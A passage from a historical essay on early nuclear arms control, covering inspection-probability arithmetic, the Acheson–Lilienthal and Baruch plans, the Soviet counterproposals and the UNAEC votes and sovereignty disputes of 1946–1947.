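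0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 9.95) ≈ 8 per cent.

The owner of a flagged plant can point out that most flagged plants are legitimate. Other governments would be unlikely to risk a war on this evidence.

Now suppose that a possession rule forbids all national plants, and that one country has hidden one anyway. Inspectors screen 1,000 ordinary factories to find it. They again have a 90 per cent chance of recognising the forbidden plant, but they mistake an ordinary factory for one only 0.1 per cent of the time, since a shoe factory does not contain miles of diffusion barriers. They can expect one false flag, and the chance that a flag is right is

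0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47 per cent.

A flag is much better evidence under the ownership rule, even though inspectors have five times as many sites to check, entirely because the rate of false alarms is lower. If inspectors mistook 1 per cent of ordinary factories for atomic plants, there would be ten false flags, and a flag would be correct about 8 per cent of the time, as under the use rule. The consultants' argument therefore works only for plants that look unlike anything else.

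The example has assumed too high a chance of detection, because a government that hides a plant will choose a place where inspectors seldom go. If inspectors have only a 30 per cent chance of spotting the plant, a flag is right about 23 per cent of the time (0.3 ÷ 1.3).

| Rule | Honest sites | Chance of detecting the cheat | False alarms per honest site | Chance that a flag is right | Chance of missing the cheat |
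|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use rule | 199 | 90% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Possession rule, good detection | 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 47% | 10% |
| Possession rule, poor detection | 1,000 | 30% | 0.1% | 23% | 70% |

Even with poor detection, a flag under the possession rule is almost three times as strong as evidence as one under the use rule. But inspectors still miss the hidden plant 70 per cent of the time. The possession rule makes the evidence clearer but does not help inspectors find hidden sites, so a government that relied on it would still need geologists, informants or aerial photographs.

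The comparison slightly understates the case for the possession rule, because a country can build a hidden plant under a use rule too. Inspectors would then have to search the 1,000 factories as well as check the 200 lawful plants. The lawful plants would also provide cover, since a country with an open atomic industry has a good explanation for buying ore and training engineers. Under a monopoly, countries would have no lawful plants of their own to misuse, and hidden plants would be harder to conceal. Someone would still have to watch the Authority's plants, but the Authority would cooperate with inspectors.

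### Uranium as the bottleneck

The consultants' plan depended on uranium, because a body that controlled all of it could not miss a bomb programme. In early 1946 a senior official reportedly said that scientists would soon get atomic energy from common materials such as clay, which no survey could have kept track of. Barnard and colleagues answered that only the heaviest nuclei split easily enough to sustain a chain reaction, which ruled out clay and left uranium. Their plan needed this to remain true for only a decade or two, and they thought the Authority could add other materials to its list later.

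The Acheson–Lilienthal Report described one other source of atomic energy, the fusion of light nuclei such as hydrogen, which powers the sun. Fusion requires temperatures of many millions of degrees, and the report said people might never achieve it on earth. The United States did in 1952, when it tested the first full-scale hydrogen bomb.

Control of uranium would also have controlled hydrogen bombs. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy explained in 1950 that their fuel is abundant, since deuterium comes from water and reactors can make tritium from lithium. But the only promising way to heat the fuel enough was to explode an ordinary atomic bomb next to it, and that bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium.

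The hydrogen bomb made small violations more dangerous. In 1946, American scientists had suggested to the UNAEC that a violation became significant when a country could secretly make one bomb a year, or five in all, though they admitted this threshold was arbitrary. The committee's staff pointed out that five illicit atomic bombs might now become five illicit hydrogen bombs, each with perhaps a thousand times the energy, and asked whether any system could be tight enough.

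The geological part of the premise held up less well than the physics. The consultants wrote that uranium was fairly abundant worldwide but occurred in high concentrations only under special geological conditions, so the Authority would need to survey and control relatively few areas. They were more careful than their contemporaries, who, Nuclear Policy 101 reports, thought uranium extremely scarce. Fred Searls, a mining engineer, soon disagreed with the consultants and advised the American delegation to the UNAEC that managing all the sources would be difficult. Wu notes that prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946.

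The plan would still have been possible with more deposits, but it would have been more intrusive. The Authority would have had to lease more land and keep more geologists in more countries, and it might have needed more access, although the consultants had hoped it would need less.

Control of mines also does not cover uranium that has already been mined. When an agreement takes effect, each country has to declare the fissile material it has made so far, and may hide some of it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy observed that this problem gets worse with every year of production. In the spring of 1946 the problem was about as small as it would ever be, because only the United States was making fissile material in quantity.

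### A programme too large to hide

In one chapter the consultants wrote that a bomb programme big enough to be a threat would involve so many difficult steps that it "should be impossible to hide". But in another they warned that such an effort, "however vast", might be concealed, although they believed the right measures could reduce the danger.

Probability gives some support to the optimistic view that a weapons programme with many parts can be easy to detect even when each part is well hidden. A country that wants bombs has to run a mine, a refinery, an enrichment plant or reactor, and a weapons workshop. If inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding each of the four, and the chances are independent, they have a 76 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.7⁴). Under a possession rule, finding one is enough to show a violation.

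The chances of finding each site are unlikely to be independent, though. A police state that can keep foreigners away from its enrichment plant can probably keep them away from its mines too. In the extreme case, where inspectors find either all four sites or none, the chance of detection falls back to 30 per cent, the same as for a single site.

According to Wu, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear research in 1944 and stopped releasing any information about it. When Byrnes met the leaders of the American delegation in 1946, he told them the Russians did not seem to know much about atomic energy. Conant had learned nothing about their work during his visit to Moscow. The Americans took this to mean there was little to learn, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later.

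This is evidence that a large programme can be invisible to foreigners without access to the country. It is weaker evidence against the consultants' plan, under which geologists would have looked for uranium in Soviet territory and Authority staff would have worked in Soviet plants. But it does mean that the argument relied too much on the effort being "vast", because detection also depends on inspectors being allowed to look.

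Enrichment plants also became smaller, as the consultants had feared. Gas centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning the uranium at high speed, use a small fraction of the electricity that diffusion needs and fit into much smaller buildings. Oak Ridge's size and power demand had been among the best clues an inspector could have.

### Denatured fuel and the clarification of April 1946

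Denaturing was the weakest of the technical premises. It mixes in another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight. Isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, so a chemist cannot separate them. Uranium-235 can be diluted with uranium-238, and plutonium left in a reactor for a long time builds up plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons. In a simple bomb, these neutrons can start the chain reaction too soon, so the bomb blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has split.

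The consultants wrote that no known method would make an effective explosive out of denatured material. They doubted that one could be found and thought the search would take a major scientific effort. Secrecy prevented them from explaining the details, and some newspaper readers concluded that scientists had found a way to make atomic energy harmless.

Groves then called together a group of Manhattan Project scientists to correct this impression. Twelve of them, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, signed a statement (reproduced by Atomic Archive) that the State Department released on 9 April 1946, twelve days after the report. They said that removing the added isotope would require plants of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller, and that building them and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years.

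A country that already had the plants would need only some months. The scientists therefore warned against counting on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. They added that in some cases a bomb made from denatured material would still explode, though with much less force. They concluded that denaturing could make a control system more flexible but could not remove the danger by itself. The report had not claimed otherwise, although it had relied on denaturing to put power stations on the safe list.

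According to Nuclear Policy 101, some of the scientists knew in 1946 that better designs, such as a bomb with a hollow core, might overcome the problem of stray neutrons. American tests in the late 1940s showed that these designs worked. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, which has a high share of plutonium-240. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* gives the yield as less than 20 kilotons and says the government declassified the fact of the test in 1977.

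People still argue about what the test proved. Jones writes in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium…?* (2013) that it ought to have settled whether such plutonium can be used in weapons, but became controversial itself because the government released so few details. The plutonium's exact composition affects how far the result applies to the used fuel of modern power stations, but it matters less for the 1946 plan, which depended on denatured plutonium being unusable in weapons.

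Denaturing therefore works for uranium but not for plutonium. A country cannot make a bomb from uranium that contains only a few per cent uranium-235 without enriching it further. But a reactor that runs on diluted uranium also makes plutonium, and Nuclear Policy 101 explains that the consultants assumed in their classification that this plutonium would be unusable in a bomb too.

Without that assumption, large power reactors move from the safe list towards the dangerous one. The consultants had allowed for such a change in principle, but power stations were the main thing they had left to nations and companies. If the Authority had had to run these as well, the plan would have come close to the total monopoly that the consultants had thought hard to live under.

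### Spreading the plants as insurance against seizure

An international body that owned enrichment plants would still have to put them in some country's territory, and the host government could send in soldiers. The consultants did not think the Authority could defend itself. They imagined at most a small United Nations guard, little more than a token.

The consultants wanted to spread the plants among countries. In 1946 all the important ones were in the United States, and other nations had to trust American intentions or build their own in secret. In a chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive, the consultants proposed a "strategic balance", which they expected the Authority's charter to lay down in advance. If one country seized the plants on its soil, its rivals could take over similar plants on theirs, so no country would gain much by moving first.

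The Authority would have had to site its dangerous plants to keep a military balance between countries, even if that meant building them where electricity was already cheap. It could sell the power they generated to the host government at the plant, and the government would distribute it as it chose. Licensed power stations could go wherever they were most useful, and the consultants suggested letting countries bid for them.

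The Authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material as small as it economically could, and denature or dilute them where possible. The consultants estimated that, with these precautions, a country that seized a plant would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. The seizure would be obvious to everyone within hours. Of the plan's features, this best met the demand for early and unmistakable danger signals, and unlike the search for hidden plants, it did not depend on inspectors.

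However, a country would have needed a year to make a bomb only if the precautions worked. Nuclear Policy 101 points out that a country with pure uranium-235 or plutonium could put it into a prepared weapon within days or even hours. Denatured plutonium would have given less protection than the consultants hoped. Any country that had kept a few bombs from before the agreement would not have needed the year.

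The balance would also bring some countries closer to a bomb, because a country without atomic plants would get one on its territory, with trained staff nearby. The consultants accepted this because they were thinking about the major powers, each of which could probably have built its own plants eventually. Small countries would have had no plants to seize and would have depended on larger countries for protection. The value of a year's warning to them would have depended on what their allies were willing to do with it, and on this the consultants wrote only that other nations could "take all possible measures of defense".

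## The Baruch Plan, the Soviet counterproposal and the vote of December 1946

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report explained how the Authority would work once it was running, but not how to reach that point from a world in which one country had all the bombs. In a chapter on the transition, which Atomic Archive reproduces, the consultants left most of the sequence of steps to negotiation. They thought the sequence might determine whether other governments accepted the plan, but not whether it could work.

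The Baruch Plan fixed only the first step in the transition to international control. The Atomic Development Authority would first have to find the world's uranium and thorium and gain control of them, since everything else depended on that. Foreign geologists would therefore have entered the Soviet Union at the start. The United States would give up its bombs, its fissile material, its Oak Ridge plants and its plutonium plants at Hanford on a schedule that governments had yet to agree on.

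The United States would share its knowledge just as gradually. The members of the UNAEC would need some secret theory to understand the plan at all, but the Authority would get practical know-how only as it entered each field. The consultants could not say how much time the theory alone would save a rival. It might be none, or a year or so.

If the plan collapsed halfway, the plants would still be on American soil, and the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This met the consultants' criterion that a failed plan must leave the United States relatively secure. It also gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse, because the Soviets would have shown foreigners where their uranium was and received little in return.

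### What Baruch changed

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised Woodrow Wilson and Roosevelt, to represent the United States on the UNAEC. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman wanted someone whom Congress and conservatives would accept, and soon regretted the choice. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and chose advisers from among his friends, who knew little about atomic energy. He presented his own version of the plan at the UNAEC's first meeting, on 14 June.

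Most of it came from the consultants. In his speech, Baruch proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control all dangerous activities, spread its plants around the world and license safer work. He repeated the argument that a dangerous plant in anyone else's hands would be an unmistakable warning. But the consultants had written little about what should happen to a country that broke the rules, and Baruch put punishment at "the very heart" of the matter. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences:

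- having or using an atomic bomb illegally
- having or separating material suitable for a bomb illegally
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or held its licence
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one.

Most of these offences require no proof of what the offender meant to do with the material, which is the advantage of a possession rule. Baruch left the severity of the penalties to the nations, and suggested that they could also punish individuals, as the Allies were doing at Nuremberg. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the possible punishments included atomic attack, which Baruch's wording does not mention but does not rule out.

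A permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed any penalty against itself, so Baruch proposed that no veto should protect a country that broke its atomic promises. He asked for no other change to the veto. His main argument was that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left no time for a long debate.

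Baruch called for the Authority to gather information on the whole world's uranium and thorium as one of its earliest tasks. Zaidi and Dafoe also count an early survey of Soviet raw materials among his changes, but the consultants had already put raw materials first. Baruch was more specific about the American side of the bargain. The United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of those it had, only when the control system was working effectively and the punishments were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn from the survey and then withdraw with little loss.

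The last change left room for private mines under some kind of supervision, whereas the consultants had wanted the Authority to do the mining itself. Baruch wanted ore under the Authority's "dominion", in a form that would depend on the geology and economics of each deposit, with as little interference as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements. Zaidi and Dafoe overstate the change when they say that he shifted responsibility for mining and refining to private companies.

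Private mines would have made inspection harder, because inspectors would have had to measure the ore and follow it to the refinery. The consultants had hoped to avoid that kind of accounting.

### Gromyko's ban

On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first. Governments would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months. They would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violations, according to Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a New Zealand newspaper report. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and see that countries kept the agreement, and the veto would apply throughout.

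Gromyko's critics took him to mean that a government that built a bomb would answer only to its own courts. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he denied this on 31 July, telling a UNAEC committee that his plan presupposed Security Council action, with sanctions if necessary. But the five permanent members, the countries most likely to build a bomb, could veto sanctions, so in practice the critics were right about them.

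| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Authority manages the dangerous plants, owns the fissile material they make and has "dominion" over ore | Nations keep their mines and plants |
| Inspection | The Authority's staff have free access, and inspect partly through surveys and licensing | A committee under the Security Council checks compliance, by methods the proposal leaves open |
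| Order of steps | Control first; the United States gives up its bombs once the system works | Ban first; all countries destroy their bombs within three months |
| Punishment | Penalties that the treaty fixes in advance | National criminal law, plus Security Council sanctions |
| Veto | None over punishment | Kept |

Gromyko's proposal would have banned nations from having bombs but allowed them to have plants that could make them. Dmitry Manuilsky, the delegate of Soviet Ukraine, defended this approach two years later in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948). He argued that the danger came from the men who ordered the bombs, not from uranium ore. If Chicago wanted to stop the slaughter of cattle, he said, it would forbid the slaughter and check that the butchers obeyed. He added that only butchers who wanted to evade the ban would ask the city to start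 by controlling the ore used to make their knives.

Manuilsky's comparison fails because a city can easily see whether its slaughterhouses are working. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) describes detecting secret bomb-making itself as "almost impossible". The commission concluded that a control system had to stop countries from building up fissile material.

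Manuilsky also pointed out that nobody had demanded control of the chemical industry before banning poison gas. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, had already used the example of gas to argue the opposite. In a speech reported in Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, he said that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteria, yet all the major states had gone on researching both.

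Each side asked the other to start with a step it could not easily reverse. The United States would have kept its bombs and learned where the Soviet uranium was if Baruch's plan had collapsed after the survey. If Gromyko's had collapsed after three months, the United States would have destroyed its bombs, while the Soviet Union could have continued its programme in secret. But the Americans would still have had their plants and experts, and could have made new bombs sooner than any other country could make its first.

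### The talks from July to December

In July the Australian chairman of an informal subcommittee of the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) reported disagreement over whether to ban the bomb in a separate treaty or as part of a general plan, what controls the plan should include, and how those controls should fit into the United Nations. On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan outright. Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) places the rejection at a closed meeting of the Security Council, but the UNAEC lists a meeting of one of its own committees that day.

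A week later that committee asked the delegations' scientists whether effective control was technically possible. The scientists met almost daily in August, using only published information, and found no scientific reason to think it was impossible. They took no position on whether it was politically possible. The Soviet member voted for their report in September, but with the reservation that most of its conclusions were hypothetical because the information was limited.

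From mid-October, delegates and experts met about twice a week to work out which safeguards each stage of atomic production would need. They concluded that an international agency would have to manage the plants that made fissile material, while licences and periodic inspection would be enough for small research reactors. The agency's staff would also need wide freedom of movement, including the right to survey on the ground and from the air. Hidden mines, enrichment plants and reactors had features that would help inspectors recognise them, but refineries would be harder to find.

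This was the first international review of the consultants' reasoning, and it supported them on the most dangerous plants but not on mines. The UN Atomic Energy Commission stated that international ownership of mines and of ore in the ground was "not to be regarded as mandatory", and relied on strict accounting instead. The system it envisaged therefore combined a use rule for mining with a possession rule for the plants that made fissile material. Even so, it expected to need aerial surveys to find hidden sites.

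The Soviet position was shifting too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* traces the change through papers from Stalin's files. On 12 October Dmitry Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position was weak because it appeared to oppose all verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 9 November he approved a proposal from Molotov for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

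Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* is therefore wrong to say that neither side "budged an inch". But Molotov suggested the inspection bodies because the Americans were attacking the Soviet Union for its silence on control, and he had denounced the Baruch Plan before the General Assembly days earlier. He had also warned that other countries might answer American atomic bombs with their own, "and perhaps something else".

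On 13 November the UNAEC decided to report by the end of the year, when its membership would change. Baruch submitted his proposed findings and recommendations on 5 December, and Gromyko (1946) sent the text to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*. In that version, the permanent members of the Security Council would agree not to use their veto to protect a violator. The final version said more bluntly that no legal right, "by 'veto' or otherwise", could shield a wilful violator from the consequences. It also barred governments from vetoing the agency's everyday work.

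Gromyko accepted the last point. He told the UNAEC on 30 December that control and inspection bodies should decide by majority "in appropriate cases". He would not give up the veto over sanctions, which he said the Charter guaranteed, and he still wanted a separate, immediate ban on atomic weapons.

The Soviet Union also had reason to dislike the recommendation that the UNAEC supervise the transition and decide when each stage was complete. The UNAEC took its decisions by simple majority, and most of its members were on good terms with the United States. In principle they could have told the Americans that it was time to give up their bombs, but the Soviet Union would have had to trust them to do so.

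### The vote of 30 December

The UNAEC adopted its report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The ten were Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Egypt, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States (Kihss, 1946, in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*). Poland's delegate, Oscar Lange, praised the commission's "great work" but objected that some passages lacked the agreement of all five great powers.

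Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council and write that people understood the abstentions as an effective veto. The vote cannot have taken place there, because twelve countries voted or abstained and the Council had only eleven members. Canada, one of the ten in favour, was not on the Council that year. Other accounts, including OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, date the vote to 31 December, the date on the report itself.

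The UNAEC decided by majority, so the abstentions could not block its report, and even a Soviet "no" would not have stopped it. The Security Council does not treat an abstention as a veto either.

The Soviet Union could, however, block further action, because the UNAEC could only make recommendations. In March 1947 the UN Security Council asked the commission for a second report. In June 1948 the Council considered a draft resolution approving the commission's work but did not adopt it. The Council then voted nine to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining, to send all the reports to the General Assembly.

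The monopoly also needed a treaty, which under the report would take effect only when every country necessary to its success had ratified it. The Soviet Union was one of those countries, and no voting rule could have made it ratify.

Kihss called the vote a triumph for the American plan and said the veto over punishment was the only major disagreement left. This was too optimistic, since Gromyko was still demanding that the ban come first. And the ten countries had approved only an interim report, which left the agency's detailed powers, finances, staff and transition for later.

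### Why the talks failed

The order of steps is the explanation that best fits the two proposals. In September 1946 Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, put the Soviet case in an attack on Baruch's approach, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two cards were that the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. He added that the United States had bombs, bombers and bases around the world, and was asking to see both cards before deciding whether to continue the game.

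Agreeing on who should go first might have helped, but the two sides could still have failed over monitoring. The Americans wanted enough access to be sure that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb in secret. Stalin saw that much access as a threat, because foreigners would learn about far more than uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied both sides.

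The veto clause got more attention than it deserved. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all criticised Baruch's insistence on it. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, by war if necessary, whatever happened in the Security Council. The final report came close to this position when it noted that a grave violation might justify self-defence, which the Charter allows without a vote.

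Removing the veto might still have helped smaller countries, because a Council decision binds every member and would have made it harder for their allies to stay out. But neither great power would have relied on the clause for its safety. Baruch emphasized it so heavily in public that he left himself little room to trade it away.

Stalin's determination to have a bomb was a more serious obstacle to agreement. He began a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians think he was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He was confident of catching up with the Americans and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was "certain" Stalin would not have given up building the bomb. His recollection is not strong evidence by itself, but the timing of the programme supports it.

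Many Americans did not want to give up the bomb either. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that Truman refused to part with American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet troops who stayed in Europe while American soldiers went home. Groves would have given it up only if nations had first agreed to an enforceable ban on war, which he did not expect. Many officials also believed that the American monopoly would last for years, so they saw little urgency in reaching an agreement.

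Zaidi and Dafoe think that by the middle of 1946 both governments were using the talks for propaganda. The Americans had given up whatever hope they had, and the Soviets wanted to embarrass them and learn about their bomb programme. Molotov's cables to Stalin are consistent with this view. But propaganda explains the length of the talks better than their failure, because a government that negotiates for show has usually already decided that it does not expect, or want, an agreement.

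Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one cause would not have saved it. This seems right about Stalin's programme and the conflict over access, either of which could probably have made the talks fail alone. It is less convincing about the veto, which the two sides might have settled if they had agreed on everything else.

The talks failed before the Authority was created, so they provide little evidence about whether international ownership would have made cheating easier to detect. The monopoly's supporters and opponents disagreed mainly over how to begin and who would be vulnerable while the system was incomplete.

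### Whether a different offer might have worked

The United States could have offered much more with little loss of military strength. It had about seven atomic bombs in January 1946, although Zaidi and Dafoe report that one of its war plans that month assumed 196. It could have stopped assembling bombs on the day the uranium survey began and let inspectors monitor its fissile material, much as Bush had suggested to Byrnes the previous November. Soviet inspectors could have visited Oak Ridge while the Authority's geologists visited Soviet mines. Baruch could also have dropped the veto clause.

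The events of the autumn give this argument some support. Bad publicity alone made Stalin accept permanent inspection bodies, and Gromyko then accepted majority voting inside them, so real concessions might have brought more. Gromyko's later remark about Stalin also supports the argument, since he added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his atomic weapons. An American offer to give them up early might have weakened one of Stalin's reasons for building his own.

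But the argument holds only if Stalin would have let foreigners into Soviet mines and plants, and he never came close to doing so. He risked little by accepting inspection bodies in principle when no treaty was in sight. He had also started his bomb programme before the United States made him any offer.

Zaidi and Dafoe therefore think that only much larger changes could have produced an agreement, such as the Soviet Union accepting a junior position in the world, or the two countries having equal forces and fewer quarrels in Europe and Asia. They also mention one historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

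A simultaneous exchange was unlikely to succeed, but it would have tested, at little risk, whether the order of steps was the real obstacle. If Stalin had refused, the United States could have resumed making bombs after a short pause, with better evidence that it was not. If he had accepted, geologists might have been working in the Soviet Union well before its first atomic test in 1949.

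## The dispute over sovereignty, 1946 to 1949

The UNAEC spent most of 1947 working out what an international atomic body would own, run and inspect. It adopted its second report that September by ten votes to one. The Soviet Union, which had abstained on the first report, voted against this one, and Poland abstained (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1947). The delegates called the body an international control agency, but in substance it was still the Atomic Development Authority. Once the report had set out the agency's powers, governments and critics could argue about exactly what states would lose.

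### What states would have given up

The delegates held that the world could not be secure while nations or individuals owned atomic raw materials, nuclear fuel or dangerous plants. According to Wu, the Authority would own these instead, as "a trust exercised on behalf of signatory States jointly". A country could keep its uranium mines, but the ore would belong to the Authority once it came out of the ground. The treaty would limit what the Authority could do with its property, and the Authority would need each government's agreement on the price of ore and the sites of plants.

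The Authority would also have run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, so a government with these facilities on its territory could not have told their managers what to produce.

The treaty would set quotas for the number of plants and the size of the stockpile in each country, to keep the strategic balance that the consultants had proposed. The delegates did not want the Authority to set the quotas, because the quotas affected the security of the whole world. Putting them in the treaty would have given a country in the minority some protection, since the majority could not vote to put all the plants elsewhere. But a country that wanted more than its quota would have had to persuade the others to change the treaty.

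In 1946 the UNAEC recommended that the Authority's staff have "unimpeded rights of ingress, egress, and access" throughout every member's territory. The second report restricted aerial surveys and searches for hidden plants. The sociologist Edward Shils, in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* (1948), considered these restrictions the majority's biggest effort to allow for Soviet sensitivities.

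### Whether ownership was less invasive

Authority ownership of enrichment plants would have ended the need for inspectors to check on a national government that might be cheating them. The consultants had imagined 300 such inspectors at a single national plant. In an Authority plant, the managers and auditors would have worked for the same employer. But the host government would have had resident managers in place of visiting inspectors. Shils wrote that the Soviets were alarmed by the prospect of an "army of foreign inspectors and factory managers" on their territory.

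Inspecting a plant is also hard to separate from managing it. A UNAEC committee pointed out in 1946 that inspectors might need a plant to operate in a particular way so that they could check it, at which point "inspection verges on supervision". In 1948, Gromyko rejected continuous inspection as equivalent to management.

Inspectors would have had to search for hidden plants even if an international authority had owned all the lawful ones. The same was true of a moratorium on all large-scale atomic energy, which some American scientists had proposed and which would have left no lawful plants to watch. Shils pointed out that inspectors would still have needed to survey freely from the air and monitor mining. Without those rights, they would have had to roam through each country's factories.

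The trade-off between ownership and inspection therefore differed between countries. The United States had large atomic plants and a fairly open society. International ownership would have spared it many inspectors at Oak Ridge, but it would have had to hand over Oak Ridge itself. The Soviet Union had little atomic industry to inspect and much else that it wanted to keep secret. Most of the intrusion there would have come from the search for hidden plants, which ownership did little to reduce.

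### The Soviet case

In July 1946 Gromyko told a UNAEC committee that inspection was incompatible with state sovereignty. By the following March he accepted inspection but attacked international ownership and management as "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". He said they would lead to interference in "the internal affairs and internal life of States", and eventually to arbitrary decisions about matters that belonged to national governments.

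Gromyko put it more bluntly in June 1948, according to the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He said the Baruch Plan would create "a sort of international trust for the production of atomic energy", which American financial and industrial monopolies would run as they saw fit. By "trust" he meant a cartel, whereas the UNAEC had used the word for property held on behalf of others.

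The Soviet government had good reason to fear being outvoted, because most of the Authority's members would have been countries that regularly voted with the United States. The government owned and planned Soviet industry, so a body that decided how much reactor fuel to make and which power stations to license would have controlled part of the plan. Even in good faith, a cautious board might have refused a Soviet reactor over doubts that it would have overlooked in Canada.

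Gromyko also argued that international ownership "precludes in point of fact international control as such", because an owner that inspects its own plants has no outside check. The consultants had relied on members of the Authority's mixed staff to watch one another, but this would not have reassured a government that expected most of them to be on the other side.

He complained more specifically about timing, saying that the Americans had a detailed programme for controlling raw materials but had set no date for inspecting the plants that made nuclear fuel, and that the important plants were American. In February 1947 he proposed inspecting all such plants as soon as a convention took effect, and he later accepted an amendment to begin inspecting mines at the same time. By his account, the Americans replied that the stages were a separate question, to be settled later.

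The quotas partly addressed the Soviet fear of a hostile majority, and Gromyko showed some interest in them in August 1947. But Shils thought Soviet leaders also feared what foreigners would learn about the country and what Soviet citizens would learn from the foreigners, and no quota could address that.

In *International Control of Atomic Energy*, Oppenheimer (1948) recalled the prevalent American view that atomic control was an opportunity "to cause a decisive change in the whole trend of Soviet policy". He meant a change towards openness and cooperation, but Soviet leaders who depended on secrecy could reasonably see that as a threat to their rule.

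### Blackett on the value of atomic power

The British physicist Patrick Blackett made the economic argument against the plan in his 1948 book, *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy*. He argued that atomic power would be worth more to a country short of energy than to the United States, which had abundant fuel and electricity. A long delay in developing it would do Americans little harm but might hold back Soviet industry. An Authority with a Western majority would therefore control a technology that mattered more to the Soviet Union, the country being outvoted, than to the West.

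The quotas made this problem worse. If two rival blocs were allowed the same number of plants to keep the military balance, the bloc with less fuel of its own would get no extra plants to meet its greater need. A quota based on need would solve this, but would give the needier bloc more plants to seize.

Oppenheimer was much less hopeful about atomic power. He expected useful power to take years and perhaps decades of engineering, and thought no honest evaluation could present it as immediate help for "a devastated and fuel-hungry world". The Soviet Union's first atomic power station, which opened at Obninsk in 1954, produced only about five megawatts. The country also had plenty of coal, oil and rivers, although often far from its factories.

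This weakens Blackett's argument for the 1940s but not for later decades. Such a treaty had no planned end, so the Soviet Union would have had to judge how great a burden its quota might be in 1970 as well as in 1950. Blackett was right that the burden would fall unequally, even though nobody could say how large it would be.

### American reluctance

American businessmen disliked international ownership too. One mining executive told Baruch that an international administration would upset wages and be very hard to manage with so many nationalities. John Hancock, a banker on Baruch's team, argued that a country would never accept international ownership of a mine that produced uranium as a by-product of a more important metal. Wu reports that Hancock preferred more inspection to more ownership, and that Acheson told him the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard. Within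 a year the Soviet Union proposed inspection and rejected ownership.

The US Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 prohibited exchanging information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Congress could therefore hold up the sharing of this information, whatever the UNAEC decided about the stages of the transition. The Senate would also have had to approve the treaty.

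The armed forces were wary of giving up the bomb. General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, warned Baruch in June 1946 that a hurried agreement to abolish atomic weapons might leave no way to restrain a great power that broke it. Oppenheimer admitted that the bomb gave the United States military advantages "which we only reluctantly would lay down". He thought Americans really wanted the rest of the world to trust them as the sole owners of atomic weapons, and that this wish stood "in bleak contradiction" to their own proposals.

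Nobody found out how strong this reluctance was, because Soviet opposition meant Congress never had to vote on handing over Oak Ridge. Shils believed that most politically interested Americans sincerely favoured international control in 1946, but that they might have disliked it once they had it, and even withdrawn.

### The Soviet inspection proposals of June 1947

On 11 June 1947 Gromyko presented the first detailed Soviet plan for control. Nations would keep their mines and plants, and an international commission would inspect them periodically, audit their accounts and set technical rules for running them. The commission could also ask governments for information and make recommendations to the Security Council. This was a considerable change from the previous October, when Gromyko had said that national control would be enough even for an inventory of uranium deposits.

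| | Majority plan | Soviet proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | Nations own and run them |
| Checks on known plants | The Authority's own staff are always there | Inspectors visit periodically |
| Hidden plants | Surveys and searches, within limits | Special investigations when there are grounds for suspicion |
| Research on atomic weapons | The Authority only | Nobody |
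| Existing bombs | Countries dispose of them as the control system takes shape | Countries destroy them within three months, under a separate convention |

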